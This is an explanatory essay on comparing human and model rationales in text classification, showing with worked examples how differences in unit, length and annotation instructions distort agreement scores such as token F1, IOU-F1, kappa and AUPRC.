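# Why comparing human and machine explanations can mislead: differences in unit, form and completeness between rationales

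## What rationales are and why they are compared

In natural language processing, a rationale is the reason a person or model gives for a decision about a text. The decision is usually a classification, such as whether a review is positive or negative, a post is hateful or harmless, or a claim is true or false given the evidence. The rationale may be a piece of the text or a short reason in new words. Researchers collect rationales from people, extract them from models, and often judge a model's rationales by how closely they match the human ones.

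Take an invented film review: "The plot is thin, and the trailer gives away the ending. But the two leads are a joy to watch, and I left the cinema grinning." A reader who labels it positive could justify the label in at least four ways:

- with single words: "joy", "grinning"
- with a phrase: "a joy to watch"
- with a whole sentence: everything from "But" to "grinning"
- with a written reason: "The story is weak, but the reviewer enjoyed the acting enough to recommend the film."

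These answers use much the same evidence, and few people would call any of them wrong, but a program that counts shared words would find little overlap between some of them. The single-word answer covers two of the sentence's fifteen words.

A human rationale is whatever a person marks or writes to justify a label. A model rationale is what a model, or a method applied to it, gives as the reason for an output. Both can vary in unit (also called "granularity"), which is the size of their pieces, such as words, phrases, sentences or paragraphs. Both can also be extractive or free-text. An extractive rationale, or highlight, consists of pieces of the input. A free-text rationale gives a reason in new sentences and may mention things that are not in the input.

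Highlights also differ in whether they carry yes-or-no marks or numerical weights. A person either marks a word or leaves it alone, while a model might give "joy" a weight of 0.9 and "grinning" 0.4. Human marks become weights only when someone combines the work of several people. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of hate speech detection, compares several ways of combining highlights, each of which produces a different "human rationale" from the same marks. One keeps only the tokens (words or fragments of words) that most annotators marked, another keeps every token that anyone marked, and a third gives each token a graded value so that disagreement stays visible.

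Exhaustiveness is harder to see because the finished highlight does not show whether the annotator was aiming for it, so the reader has to check the instructions. An exhaustive rationale is meant to include all the evidence for a label, whereas other rationales include only enough to support it. For the review above, "A joy to watch" is probably enough, but an exhaustive annotator would also mark "I left the cinema grinning".

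### From training hints to reference answers

*Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) introduced rationales as a way to train classifiers on fewer labelled examples. When a review is labelled only as positive, the learning algorithm has to work out which of its many words were responsible. Highlighting the relevant passages narrows that search. One of the three researchers marked the passages that supported each label in 1,800 film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, averaging between eight and nine per review.

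For every marked passage, Zaidan and colleagues made a copy of the review with that passage deleted. The classifier, a support vector machine that learns one weight per word, then had to be less sure about the copy than about the original. For a positive review this means

$$w \cdot x - w \cdot v \ge \mu$$

where $x$ represents the review, $v$ the copy, $w$ the learned weights and $\mu$ the required margin. The algorithm could violate the condition at a cost. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on unseen reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removes about a third of the errors. Deleting the highlighted passages from the training reviews made an ordinary classifier worse. Training it on nothing but those passages made it worse still, so the highlights held a good deal of the useful evidence and left a good deal out.

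Rationales used as training hints did not need to be complete. If an annotator skipped a passage, the classifier got a little less help, but nobody was penalized for the omission. The guidelines told annotators not to go out of their way to mark everything, and Zaidan and colleagues regarded marking as a noisy process that only partly reflects the annotator's own decision. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, then built a statistical model in which the passages an annotator picks depend partly on chance.

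The purpose of human rationales changed about a decade later. *From outputs to insights* (Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2024), a survey of 88 publications, dates the change to 2016. Earlier articles mostly presented datasets for training with rationales, while later ones proposed ways to explain a model's output. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) then made human highlights a common standard for evaluating model rationales. This benchmark puts seven datasets into one format, including reports of medical trials, claims for fact-checking and the film reviews that Zaidan and Eisner had used, and it measures the overlap between model and human rationales. The human rationale thus becomes a reference rationale, and any departure from it counts against the model.

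DeYoung and colleagues recognized part of the difficulty, noting that the highlights they had inherited were enough to support a label but not always exhaustive. They collected exhaustive highlights for parts of three datasets, including the film reviews. They also declined to claim that their scores were the best available. The unit still varied, with spans highlighted in the film reviews and sentences in most of the other datasets.

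The practice still spread. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with a known or annotated right answer. It includes work on images and artificial data, so only some of it uses human highlights. According to Muscato and colleagues, evaluation in hate speech detection commonly follows ERASER. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) gives the usual justification, that strong overlap with human rationales is a good sign of a sensible selection. It adds that similarity to human rationales may be desirable even where the result departs somewhat from the network's actual reasoning. These are different reasons for wanting a high score, and one can apply where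 the other does not.

### Where model rationales come from

Many model rationales come from attribution methods, which score each input token by its importance to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the main families. Perturbation methods delete or mask a token and measure how much the output changes. Gradient methods calculate how the output would change if the token's internal representation changed slightly. LIME, a surrogate method, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. Shapley methods average a token's contribution across many combinations of tokens. Researchers have also used attention weights, which govern how a model mixes information from different tokens, as importance scores.

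The output is a number for every token, including "the" and "a". To compare these numbers with a human highlight, a researcher can either use a metric that works on rankings or choose a cut-off and keep the tokens above it. With the second option, the cut-off determines how long the model rationale is.

Other systems select text before they predict. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two components together: a generator that picks words from the input, and an encoder that predicts the label from those words alone. The training data contained no human rationales. Training minimised the expected value of

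$$\lVert \mathrm{enc}(z,x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Here $z_t$ is 1 if the generator selects word $t$ and 0 otherwise. The first term penalises predictions that differ from the true rating $y$. The $\lambda_1$ term penalises every selected word, which keeps the rationale short. The $\lambda_2$ term penalises each switch between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered words. The rationale's length and continuity therefore depend on the values the researcher chooses for $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

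Lei and colleagues tested the system on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For 994 of these reviews, annotators had recorded which aspect each sentence was about. On appearance, the best version selected 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those words were in sentences about appearance. An attention-based model that selected 13% reached 80.6%. Lei and colleagues pointed out that their model chose words while the annotations covered whole sentences. Under this scoring, selecting "a" counts as much as selecting "ruby" if both are in a sentence about appearance. The annotations also don't explain why a reviewer gave the appearance five stars, since they only record which aspect each sentence is about.

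Mendez Guzman and colleagues describe a simpler variant that uses importance scores to choose a passage and then trains a separate classifier only on such passages. DeYoung and colleagues regard systems of this general kind as faithful by construction, because the predictor never receives the rest of the text. This establishes which words the predictor received, but not how it used them or why the selecting component chose them.

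Large language models introduced another kind of rationale, the self-explanation, which a model produces when asked to explain its own answer. The explanation may come before the answer, after it, or together with it. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, began as a way to get better answers, and researchers now study it as an explanation too. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls self-explanations highly plausible but questionably faithful, partly because the model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how that process ran.

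### What a comparison is supposed to answer

Researchers may compare a model's rationale with a human one to find out whether the model uses the same evidence as people, whether people will find the explanation convincing, or whether the explanation reflects what the model computed. They have used overlap scores for all three purposes, and it matters which one they had in mind.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. Most later work relies on this distinction. For example, a text generator attached to a classifier and trained on explanations that people wrote will produce human-sounding reasons whatever the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who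 sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

They argue that plausibility is no evidence of faithfulness because nobody can tell by reading an explanation whether it matches the model's computation. Anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, nobody can write the correct explanations in advance to serve as an answer key. Human labels and highlights reflect a view of what the model ought to have done, but an explanation method has to work on wrong predictions as well as right ones, and a faithful account of a wrong prediction may look strange.

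A rationale can be useful without explaining the classifier's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its decision.

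One therefore cannot infer faithfulness from plausibility, but the evidence on whether the two tend to go together is mixed. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation across language models between plausibility, which GPT-4o rated using human-written explanations as references, and a faithfulness score based on interventions in the models' internal states. The sample was small, as the paper notes. Larger models also tended to produce better explanations in general, so the correlation may reflect overall ability and is weak evidence about any single explanation. Sun compared three types of highlight explanation and found that those linking pairs of text spans did best on most properties. For these, however, agreement with human annotations traded off against comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output changes when the highlighted text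 is removed. On this evidence, researchers who care about faithfulness have to test for it separately. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for expressing the result as a degree, since they doubt that any explanation of a complex model is perfectly faithful.

Judging whether a model uses the same evidence as people also depends on faithfulness. If the model rationale for the film review were the single word "cinema", the classifier might have relied on an irrelevant word, or it might have used relevant words that the attribution method failed to identify. Dembinsky and colleagues make this point about odd-looking explanations in general. A low agreement score doesn't show which of these happened. A high score can also mislead, because a method can highlight "joy" for a classifier that relied on something else.

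Agreement with human rationales is a more natural measure of plausibility, though still a stand-in. Muscato and colleagues define plausibility as alignment between model and human rationales. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as being convincing, whether or not the model is right or the explanation faithful. An explanation can be convincing without matching the human rationale, since a reader may be convinced by "a joy to watch" but have marked the whole sentence when asked. Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson but not a doctor. They also object to scoring against a single human explanation, because people explain the same decision differently. In *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026), annotators who chose the same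 label appeared to justify it with different structures, wording and levels of detail, although there were too few annotators to generalise from.

A human rationale may also fail to show how the person reached their decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) draws on findings from cognitive science that people may lack direct access to the processes behind their judgements and can give convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes an experimenter has secretly altered. A highlight is therefore good evidence of what a person considers a fair justification, but weaker evidence of what led to their decision.

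### Rationales that do not line up

Even when a human rationale is the right comparison, it and the model's rationale are often not comparable in form or completeness. An annotator may mark the whole second sentence of the film review, while an attribution method limited to two words returns "joy" and "grinning". Another annotator, told to mark just enough, may stop at "a joy to watch". If a model also selects "grinning", that word is counted as a false positive, even though it is evidence that the annotator had no reason to mark. Or the annotator may mark all the evidence while the researcher limits the model to one phrase, so the model appears to have missed evidence it was not allowed to include. Each of these differences would lower an overlap score even though the model did not pick worse evidence than the person.

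## How agreement scores respond to unit and length

Such a mismatch lowers some scores more than others, and simple arithmetic shows the effect on the common ones. Another invented film review is one sentence of 20 words: "This is the worst movie I have seen all year, and my friends left the cinema before it was over." Each word counts as one token, and punctuation doesn't count. A model labels the review negative and marks only the word "worst". Four people also label it negative. The first marks "worst", the second "worst movie", the third "worst movie I have seen", and the fourth, who was told to mark whole sentences, marks all 20 words.

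Agreement scores for yes-or-no rationales start from four counts. True positives (TP) are tokens that both the model and the person marked, and true negatives (TN) are tokens that neither marked. False positives (FP) are tokens that only the model marked, and false negatives (FN) are tokens that only the person marked. From these come

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

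Precision ($P$) is the share of the model's tokens that the person also marked, and recall ($R$) is the share of the person's tokens that the model also marked. Token F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* traces the F1 formula to Dice and Sørensen, who introduced it independently in statistical ecology in the 1940s.

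Intersection over union (IOU) divides the tokens that both marked by the tokens that either marked:

$$IOU = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

Cohen's kappa also takes account of the tokens that neither marked, and subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of tokens on which the model and the person made the same decision, $p$ is the share the model marked, and $q$ is the share the person marked. If the model marks "worst" and the person marks "worst movie" in a 20-token text, they agree on 19 tokens, so $p_o$ is 0.95. With $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.10$, chance agreement is 0.855, and kappa is 0.095 divided by 0.145, or about 0.66.

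| The person marked | Tokens | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | IOU | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "worst" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "worst movie" | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| "worst movie I have seen" | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| the whole review | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

The model chose the same word in every row, and every person included that word. Researchers often use cut-offs to describe kappa in words. *Predicting student outcomes using digital logs of learning behaviors* lists 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" agreement and 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair". On this scale, agreement falls from substantial to fair when the annotator includes three more words.

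### The ceiling that length imposes

The table follows from a general rule. Suppose the model marks $k$ tokens, the person marks $h$, and all the model's tokens lie inside the person's. Then $TP = k$, $FP = 0$ and $FN = h - k$. Precision is 1, recall is $k/h$, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{k+h}, \qquad IOU = \frac{k}{h}$$

These are the highest scores a rationale of $k$ tokens can reach against a longer reference, because they assume that all $k$ tokens match. When the model marks more tokens than the person, $k$ and $h$ swap places in both formulas, and precision falls instead of recall. In either case, the shorter rationale must be at least two-thirds as long as the longer one to reach a token F1 of 0.8.

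In DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark, the average length of a marked passage ranges from under two tokens in e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, to about 110 in BoolQ, which pairs yes-or-no questions with Wikipedia articles. A method that returns only the single best word can reach a token F1 of at most 0.67 against a two-token highlight, 0.06 against a 31-token passage (the average in the fact-checking dataset FEVER), and 0.02 against a BoolQ passage of average length.

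The highest possible agreement score can also vary within a dataset. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) examined six datasets and found large differences in the length of the human rationales and the share of the text they covered. It also recorded whether rationale length varied with the class. When length does vary this way, a model that always marks the same number of words will agree better with people on one class than on the other, even if it chooses words equally well on both.

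Precision alone avoids this ceiling, since it is 1 in every row of the table. Lei and colleagues' figure of 96.3% for words about a beer's appearance was a precision score. But high precision is easier to reach when the human rationale is coarser, because a word picked at random has an expected precision equal to the share of the text that the person marked. For the four annotators, that share is 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 1.

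DeYoung and colleagues point out that recall directly measures whether a model found all the evidence only when the human rationale is exhaustive, and that it is a noisy measure otherwise. Even with an exhaustive rationale, a recall of 0.20 might mean that the model missed four of five pieces of evidence, or that it found the only piece, a five-word phrase, but selected just one of its words.

Making the two rationales equal in length raises the ceiling on their agreement score to 1. *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* (2025) keeps the five words with the highest attribution scores because the human rationales in its data usually have four or five. An attribution method that gives low scores to "I" and "have" still cannot score 1 against "worst movie I have seen", because it will select two other words in their place.

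The score also depends on how a researcher averages over texts. Suppose the four highlights in the table belonged to four different 20-word reviews, and the model marked one correct word in each. The mean of the four F1 scores is 0.52. Pooling the counts first gives 4 true positives, 4 model tokens and 28 human tokens, for an F1 of 0.25, because the review with the longest highlight dominates the total. The software library ferret, which evaluates explanations, offers both calculations and averages the separate scores by default.

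### Matching spans instead of tokens

DeYoung and colleagues report token F1 and IOU-F1 for yes-or-no rationales, and the area under the precision-recall curve for numerical ones. They calculate kappa only to describe how well people agree with one another.

IOU-F1 compares spans, which are unbroken runs of marked tokens. DeYoung and colleagues thought requiring an exact match was too harsh, since one extra token would break the match but rarely change the meaning, so they borrowed a looser test, intersection over union (IOU), from computer vision. A model's span counts as a match if its IOU with some human span is greater than 0.5. Precision is the share of the model's spans that match, recall is the share of human spans that match, and IOU-F1 is their harmonic mean.

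The overlap must be "more than" 0.5, so exactly half fails. For example, "worst" against "worst movie" has a token F1 of 0.67 but an IOU-F1 of 0. The IOU-F1 scores for the table's four rows are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Later work mostly keeps the strict version. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* requires an IOU "over 0.5", and *FiD-Ex* (2020), which trained a text-generating model to return sentences from the input as its rationale, requires one higher than 0.5. But Hugging Face's *compute score*, a script for another span-matching task, accepts a value equal to its threshold. Under that rule, with a threshold of 0.5, the second row would score 1. Such ties should be common wherever highlights are a word or two long, as they are in e-SNLI.

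The threshold corrects for small disagreements about where a span begins and ends. If the model marks "the worst movie I have seen" and the person leaves out "the", the IOU is 5/6 and the match counts in full. A difference in unit cannot be corrected this way, because the IOU of two spans is at most the shorter length divided by the longer, which makes a match impossible once one span is twice as long as the other.

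In the film reviews, sentences average 21 tokens and highlighted passages 7.7. A model that selects whole sentences will therefore reach an IOU of at most 0.37 with a typical highlight, even when it selects exactly the right sentence. DeYoung and colleagues tested a model of this kind, which used one copy of the language model BERT to pick sentences and another to predict the label from them:

| | Label F1 | Token F1 | IOU-F1 |
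|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, where people marked sentences | 0.877 | 0.812 | 0.835 |
| Film reviews, where people marked spans | 0.860 | 0.145 | 0.075 |

The model predicted labels about equally well on both datasets, so a general failure on film reviews would not explain the drop in agreement. The datasets also differ in more than the unit. A film review has nearly nine highlighted passages on average, about 67 tokens in total, so a model that picks few sentences will miss most of them. If it picked one sentence of average length containing one highlight of average length, its token F1 would be about 0.18.

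*Why do you think that?* (2020) reports a similar contrast for a model that learns to select exactly one sentence without human rationales. The model's token F1 was 0.737 on FEVER and 0.078 on the film reviews. But its label F1 also fell, from 0.901 on FEVER to 0.533 on the film reviews, so poor classification may account for much of the gap, and the BERT model is better evidence that unit matters.

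When human and machine rationales both consist of whole sentences, the IOU threshold hardly affects the score. *FiD-Ex* found that IOU-F1 was very close to an F1 score requiring exact sentence matches, which is expected because different sentences don't overlap.

Span matching also penalizes gaps. Suppose the model marks "worst", "movie" and "seen", and the person marks "worst movie I have seen". Token F1 is 0.75. But the model's rationale consists of two spans, "worst movie" and "seen", whose IOUs with the human span are 0.4 and 0.2. Neither counts as a match, so IOU-F1 is 0. An attribution method that gives low scores to function words often leaves gaps like this.

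Some other scores called "IOU" would be above 0 here. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) drops the threshold, takes each span's best IOU with any span in the other rationale, and averages those values into precision and recall. On the three marked words this gives 0.34. Ferret ignores spans and calculates one IOU over all the marked tokens in the text, which gives 0.60. Readers need to know which version a results table uses before comparing its "IOU" scores with others.

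### What marking at random or marking everything earns

Besides the low ceiling, the other problem is that token F1 gives points to rationales that contain no information about the text.

Suppose people mark a share $q$ of the $N$ tokens, and a program marks tokens at random at rate $p$. It marks about $pN$ tokens, of which about $pqN$ are also in the human rationale. Precision is then about $q$ and recall about $p$, which gives

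$$F_1 \approx \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

If the program marks the same share as people do, $p = q$ and its F1 is about $q$. Marking more always helps, since the expression rises with $p$, so the best of these strategies is to mark the whole text. With $p = 1$,

$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1+q}$$

If people mark 21% of the tokens in one dataset and 45% in another, random marking at the human rate gives a token F1 of about 0.21 on the first and 0.45 on the second. Marking everything gives 0.35 and 0.62. A model that scores 0.50 on both would seem to produce equally good rationales if only the raw scores were compared. But it has done clearly better than either strategy on the first dataset, while on the second it has done barely better than random marking and worse than marking everything.

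The shares in real datasets vary more than this. According to DeYoung and colleagues, people marked 1.3% of the text in Evidence Inference, a dataset of reports on medical trials, and 27.3% in e-SNLI. Marking all the text would score about 0.03 on the first and 0.43 on the second. Instructions to annotators can change this baseline even for the same kind of text. Highlights covered 7.5% of the film reviews in the original validation set and 19.1% in a set with exhaustive highlights, which raises the score for marking everything from 0.14 to 0.32.

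These baselines make some published scores hard to interpret. The BERT model's token F1 of 0.145 on the film reviews is roughly what a model would score by marking everything if it were compared with the original highlights, and less than half of what it would score against the exhaustive ones. In the same comparison, a version of Lei and colleagues' system that learned without human rationales had the highest token F1 of the four models, 0.322, and the lowest IOU-F1, 0.012. It might have picked well-chosen words scattered through the text. It might also have marked nearly everything, which would produce one enormous span that matches no highlight but still get a token F1 of about 0.32 against exhaustive highlights. Both explanations fit the two scores, and knowing the length of the model's rationales would help to distinguish them.

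An uninformative rationale can even beat a good one. In the 20-word review, marking everything earns an F1 of 0.40 against "worst movie I have seen", while marking "worst" earns 0.33. Setting the two formulas against each other, with $q = h/N$, shows when this happens. A correct rationale of $k$ tokens scores higher than marking everything only if

$$kN > h^2$$

For the third annotator, $kN$ is 20 and $h^2$ is 25. The condition is harder to meet when the document is shorter and people highlight longer phrases.

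### Scoring a ranking

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) scores an attribution method's numbers without settling on a single cut-off. The researcher sorts the tokens from highest score to lowest, moves the cut-off down one token at a time, and records precision and recall at each step. A common way to calculate the area is

$$AUPRC \approx \sum_i P_i\,(R_i - R_{i-1})$$

where $P_i$ and $R_i$ are precision and recall for the top $i$ tokens. Recall rises only when the next token is one that the person marked, so this is the average of the precision values at those points.

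Suppose an attribution method ranks "worst" first, "movie" fourth, "seen" fifth, "have" ninth and "I" tenth among the 20 words. Against the annotator who marked "worst movie", precision is 1 at the first marked word and 2/4 at the second, so AUPRC is 0.75. Against the longer phrase, AUPRC falls to 0.61 because the method ranks "I" and "have" low. Against the whole review, AUPRC rises to 1. Every token is marked, so precision is 1 at every cut-off and any ranking would get the same score.

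AUPRC doesn't require a cut-off, but it still depends on $q$. In a long text, a random ranking has an AUPRC of about $q$. In a short text it scores somewhat higher, because one lucky placement near the top raises the score a lot. For the four annotators, random rankings of the 20 words would average 0.18, 0.22, 0.35 and 1. The attribution method's lead over random shrinks from 0.82 to 0.53, 0.26 and 0, although its ranking never changes.

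DeYoung and colleagues include a random baseline, which shows the effect in real data. LIME is an attribution method that fits a simple model around one input.

| Dataset | Share of text that people marked | AUPRC, random scores | AUPRC, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 1.3% | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 6.6% | 0.074 | 0.073 |
| Film reviews | 9.4% | 0.259 | 0.280 |
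| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 17.4% | 0.186 | 0.208 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 20.0% | 0.244 | 0.291 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 26.6% | 0.594 | 0.544 |
| e-SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 27.3% | 0.357 | 0.513 |

LIME's highest score is on CoS-E, where it does worse than random numbers. Its score on e-SNLI is slightly lower but well above chance. For most of the datasets, the random score is fairly close to the share of tokens marked. The film reviews are an exception, perhaps because the table's share comes from the training highlights, while DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive ones for the test set. CoS-E is another exception and is harder to explain. Its texts average 28 tokens, and a random ranking of 28 tokens with seven marked would average about 0.33, so neither length nor share explains its random baseline of 0.594. A formula based on $q$ is therefore a rough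 guide, and running the random baseline on the data itself is safer.

### What kappa corrects

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, compared human highlights with those that language models give for their own answers. They chose kappa over F1 because F1 does not correct for chance agreement and depends on the balance between selected and unselected tokens, so its baseline is higher when the selected share is closer to half. In their data, people had marked between 29% and 38% of the tokens in short extracts from film reviews but only 4% to 7% in news articles about forced labour. Random marking at those rates would give an F1 of about 0.3 or more on the extracts and at most 0.07 on the articles. They calculated kappa for each text and averaged the results, and they also report F1 in an appendix.

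The correction takes a simple form when the model and the person mark the same number of tokens. With $p = q$, the formula for kappa reduces to

$$\kappa = \frac{F_1 - q}{1 - q}$$

Kappa is F1 minus the score expected from random marking, rescaled so that perfect agreement is still 1. If the model with a token F1 of 0.50 on two datasets produced rationales as long as the human ones, its kappa would be 0.37 where people mark 21% of the text and 0.09 where they mark 45%. Marking everything always gives a kappa of 0. In the third annotator's case, kappa therefore correctly ranks "worst", at 0.27, above the whole review, at 0.

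Kappa does not correct for unit. If the model's $k$ tokens all lie inside the person's $h$, then

$$\kappa = \frac{2k(N-h)}{k(N-h) + h(N-k)}$$

which is equivalent to a formula in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* for the case without false positives. As the text gets longer while $k$ and $h$ stay the same, this approaches $2k/(k+h)$, the ceiling on F1. If "worst movie I have seen" were the only highlight in a review of 774 tokens, the average length in DeYoung and colleagues' film reviews, marking "worst" would have a kappa of 0.33, the same as its F1. If the annotator had marked the whole 21-token sentence around it, both scores would be 0.09. Chance contributes little when highlights cover a small part of a long document, so there is little for kappa to remove, and the penalty for using a smaller unit remains in full.

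Kappa also depends on how many unmarked words surround the highlights. The same pair of highlights has a kappa of 0.27 in the 20-word review and 0.33 in the long one.

At the other extreme, when the person marks the entire text, as the fourth annotator did, kappa is 0 for every shorter model rationale, whichever words it contains. If the model marks everything too, $p_e$ is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. A kappa of 0 usually means agreement no better than chance, but here it results only from the person leaving no words unmarked. This can easily happen when annotators mark whole sentences and the text is one sentence long.

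### Which words count

All of these scores treat every word in the human rationale as equally important. Against "worst movie I have seen", a model that marks only "I" gets the same F1, IOU and kappa as a model that marks only "worst". Swapping the ranks of "I" and "worst" also leaves AUPRC unchanged. The problem arises only because the annotator marked a phrase, since "I" scores 0 against the annotator who marked one word.

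*Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) describes overlap measures as proxies that are easy to automate but not guaranteed to reflect human intuition. It warns that a score can be unreasonably high when two rationales share words but differ in meaning, and unreasonably low when they express the same meaning in different words. For example, a model that marks "left the cinema before it was over" in the second half of the 20-word review has found a good reason to call the review negative. If the annotator marked only "worst", however, the model's F1 is 0 and its kappa is −0.10, slightly worse than marking at random.

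## What annotators were asked to mark

The length and unit of a human rationale depend largely on what researchers ask annotators to mark. Annotators asked for the most important phrases will usually stop sooner than those asked for every relevant word. The table lists what annotators were asked to mark for ten sets of human rationales. Some of the wording comes from a list of rationale datasets that Utrecht University maintains.

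| Dataset | Unit | Request | All the evidence? | Annotators and merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Words and phrases | Highlight the "most important words and phrases" that would tell someone to see the film | No | One researcher, no merging |
| Yelp-HAT (Yelp reviews) | Words and phrases | "Highlight (ALL) the words that are indicative of the chosen sentiment" | Yes | Three crowd workers per review |
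| BeerAdvocate, sentence labels | Sentences | Say which aspect of the beer each sentence discusses | Yes, but by topic | Annotators labelled 994 reviews |
| BeerAdvocate, highlights | Phrases | Highlight rationales that are "short and coherent, yet sufficient for supporting the label" | No | Five students |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | Words | Highlight the words essential to the given label | Depends on the label | One crowd worker per training pair, three per test pair |
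| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | Words | Highlight words in the question that justify the correct answer | No, one word is enough | One crowd worker, no merging |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | Sentences | Identify the sentences that a question depends on | Implied | Crowd workers |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | Sentences | Label a claim and find evidence for the label in Wikipedia | Only partly, for the sake of speed | A team of annotators |
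| HateXplain (social media posts) | Words and phrases | Highlight what could be a reason for the majority's label | No | Two or three crowd workers, averaged |
| ECtHR (human rights cases) | Paragraphs | Identify the relevant facts | Not stated | One legal expert for the 50 best-annotated cases |

The film reviews and Yelp-HAT involve nearly the same task. Zaidan and colleagues wanted hints for training a classifier, so annotators only had to mark the best evidence. Sen and colleagues, who published Yelp-HAT in 2020, wanted reference answers, so their instructions asked for "ALL" the evidence, in capitals. Marking a word that the annotator left unmarked therefore counts more heavily against a model on Yelp-HAT, because an annotator of the film reviews may have noticed the word and passed over it.

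Researchers have used two different references for reviews from BeerAdvocate, a beer-rating website. In *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012) asked whether a model could learn from ratings alone which sentences discuss each rated aspect. Sentence labels suit that question, and Lei and colleagues later used them to score rationales. In 2018, Bao and colleagues instead asked students for short highlights. In the invented sentence "It pours a deep ruby with a thin, fading head", a sentence label would cover all ten words, while a student might highlight only "deep ruby". A model that marks only "deep ruby" would have a token F1 of 0.33 against the sentence label and 1 against the highlight, so readers can't interpret a score on BeerAdvocate without knowing which reference was used.

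### A different rule for each label

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, added explanations to a large collection of sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis. The premise may entail the hypothesis, contradict it or leave it open, and in the last case the label is "neutral". Crowd workers saw the pair and its label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and then wrote an explanation that had to reuse at least half of those words. The highlighting rule depended on the label:

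- **Entailment:** highlight at least one word in the premise.
- **Contradiction:** highlight at least one word in each sentence.
- **Neutral:** highlight words in the hypothesis only.

Camburu and colleagues wanted the neutral rule to emphasise that the relation runs in one direction, and to keep workers from confusing the two sentences. The rules also helped them filter out bad explanations. But the rules affect any score that uses the highlights as a reference.

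In one of the dataset's neutral pairs, the premise describes a child laughing in a swing while a woman stands behind her. The hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing." The worker explained that "child" does not imply "daughter" and "woman" does not imply "mother". This explanation relies on four words, but the rule allows workers to highlight only the two in the hypothesis. If the worker highlighted "mother" and "daughter" and a model marked all four, the model's precision would be 0.5 and its token F1 0.67. The model would score lower for marking "child" and "woman", even though the worker's explanation relies on them.

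On neutral pairs, precision can never exceed the share of the model's marked words that are in the hypothesis. This favours classifiers that ignore the premise, which few people would want. Camburu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a network can predict 67% of the labels from the hypothesis alone, because certain words tend to go with certain labels. An attribution method applied to such a network can mark only hypothesis words, so it can't break the neutral rule. A classifier that compares "child" with "daughter" loses precision if its rationale marks both words.

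The rule also changes the baselines. In the example, marking all 33 words gives a token F1 of 0.11 against "mother" and "daughter", while marking only the 11 words of the hypothesis gives 0.31. If two workers each picked two hypothesis words at random, their expected kappa over the whole pair would be about 0.13, although a kappa of 0 is supposed to represent chance agreement. Some of the agreement between annotators on neutral pairs may therefore come from the interface.

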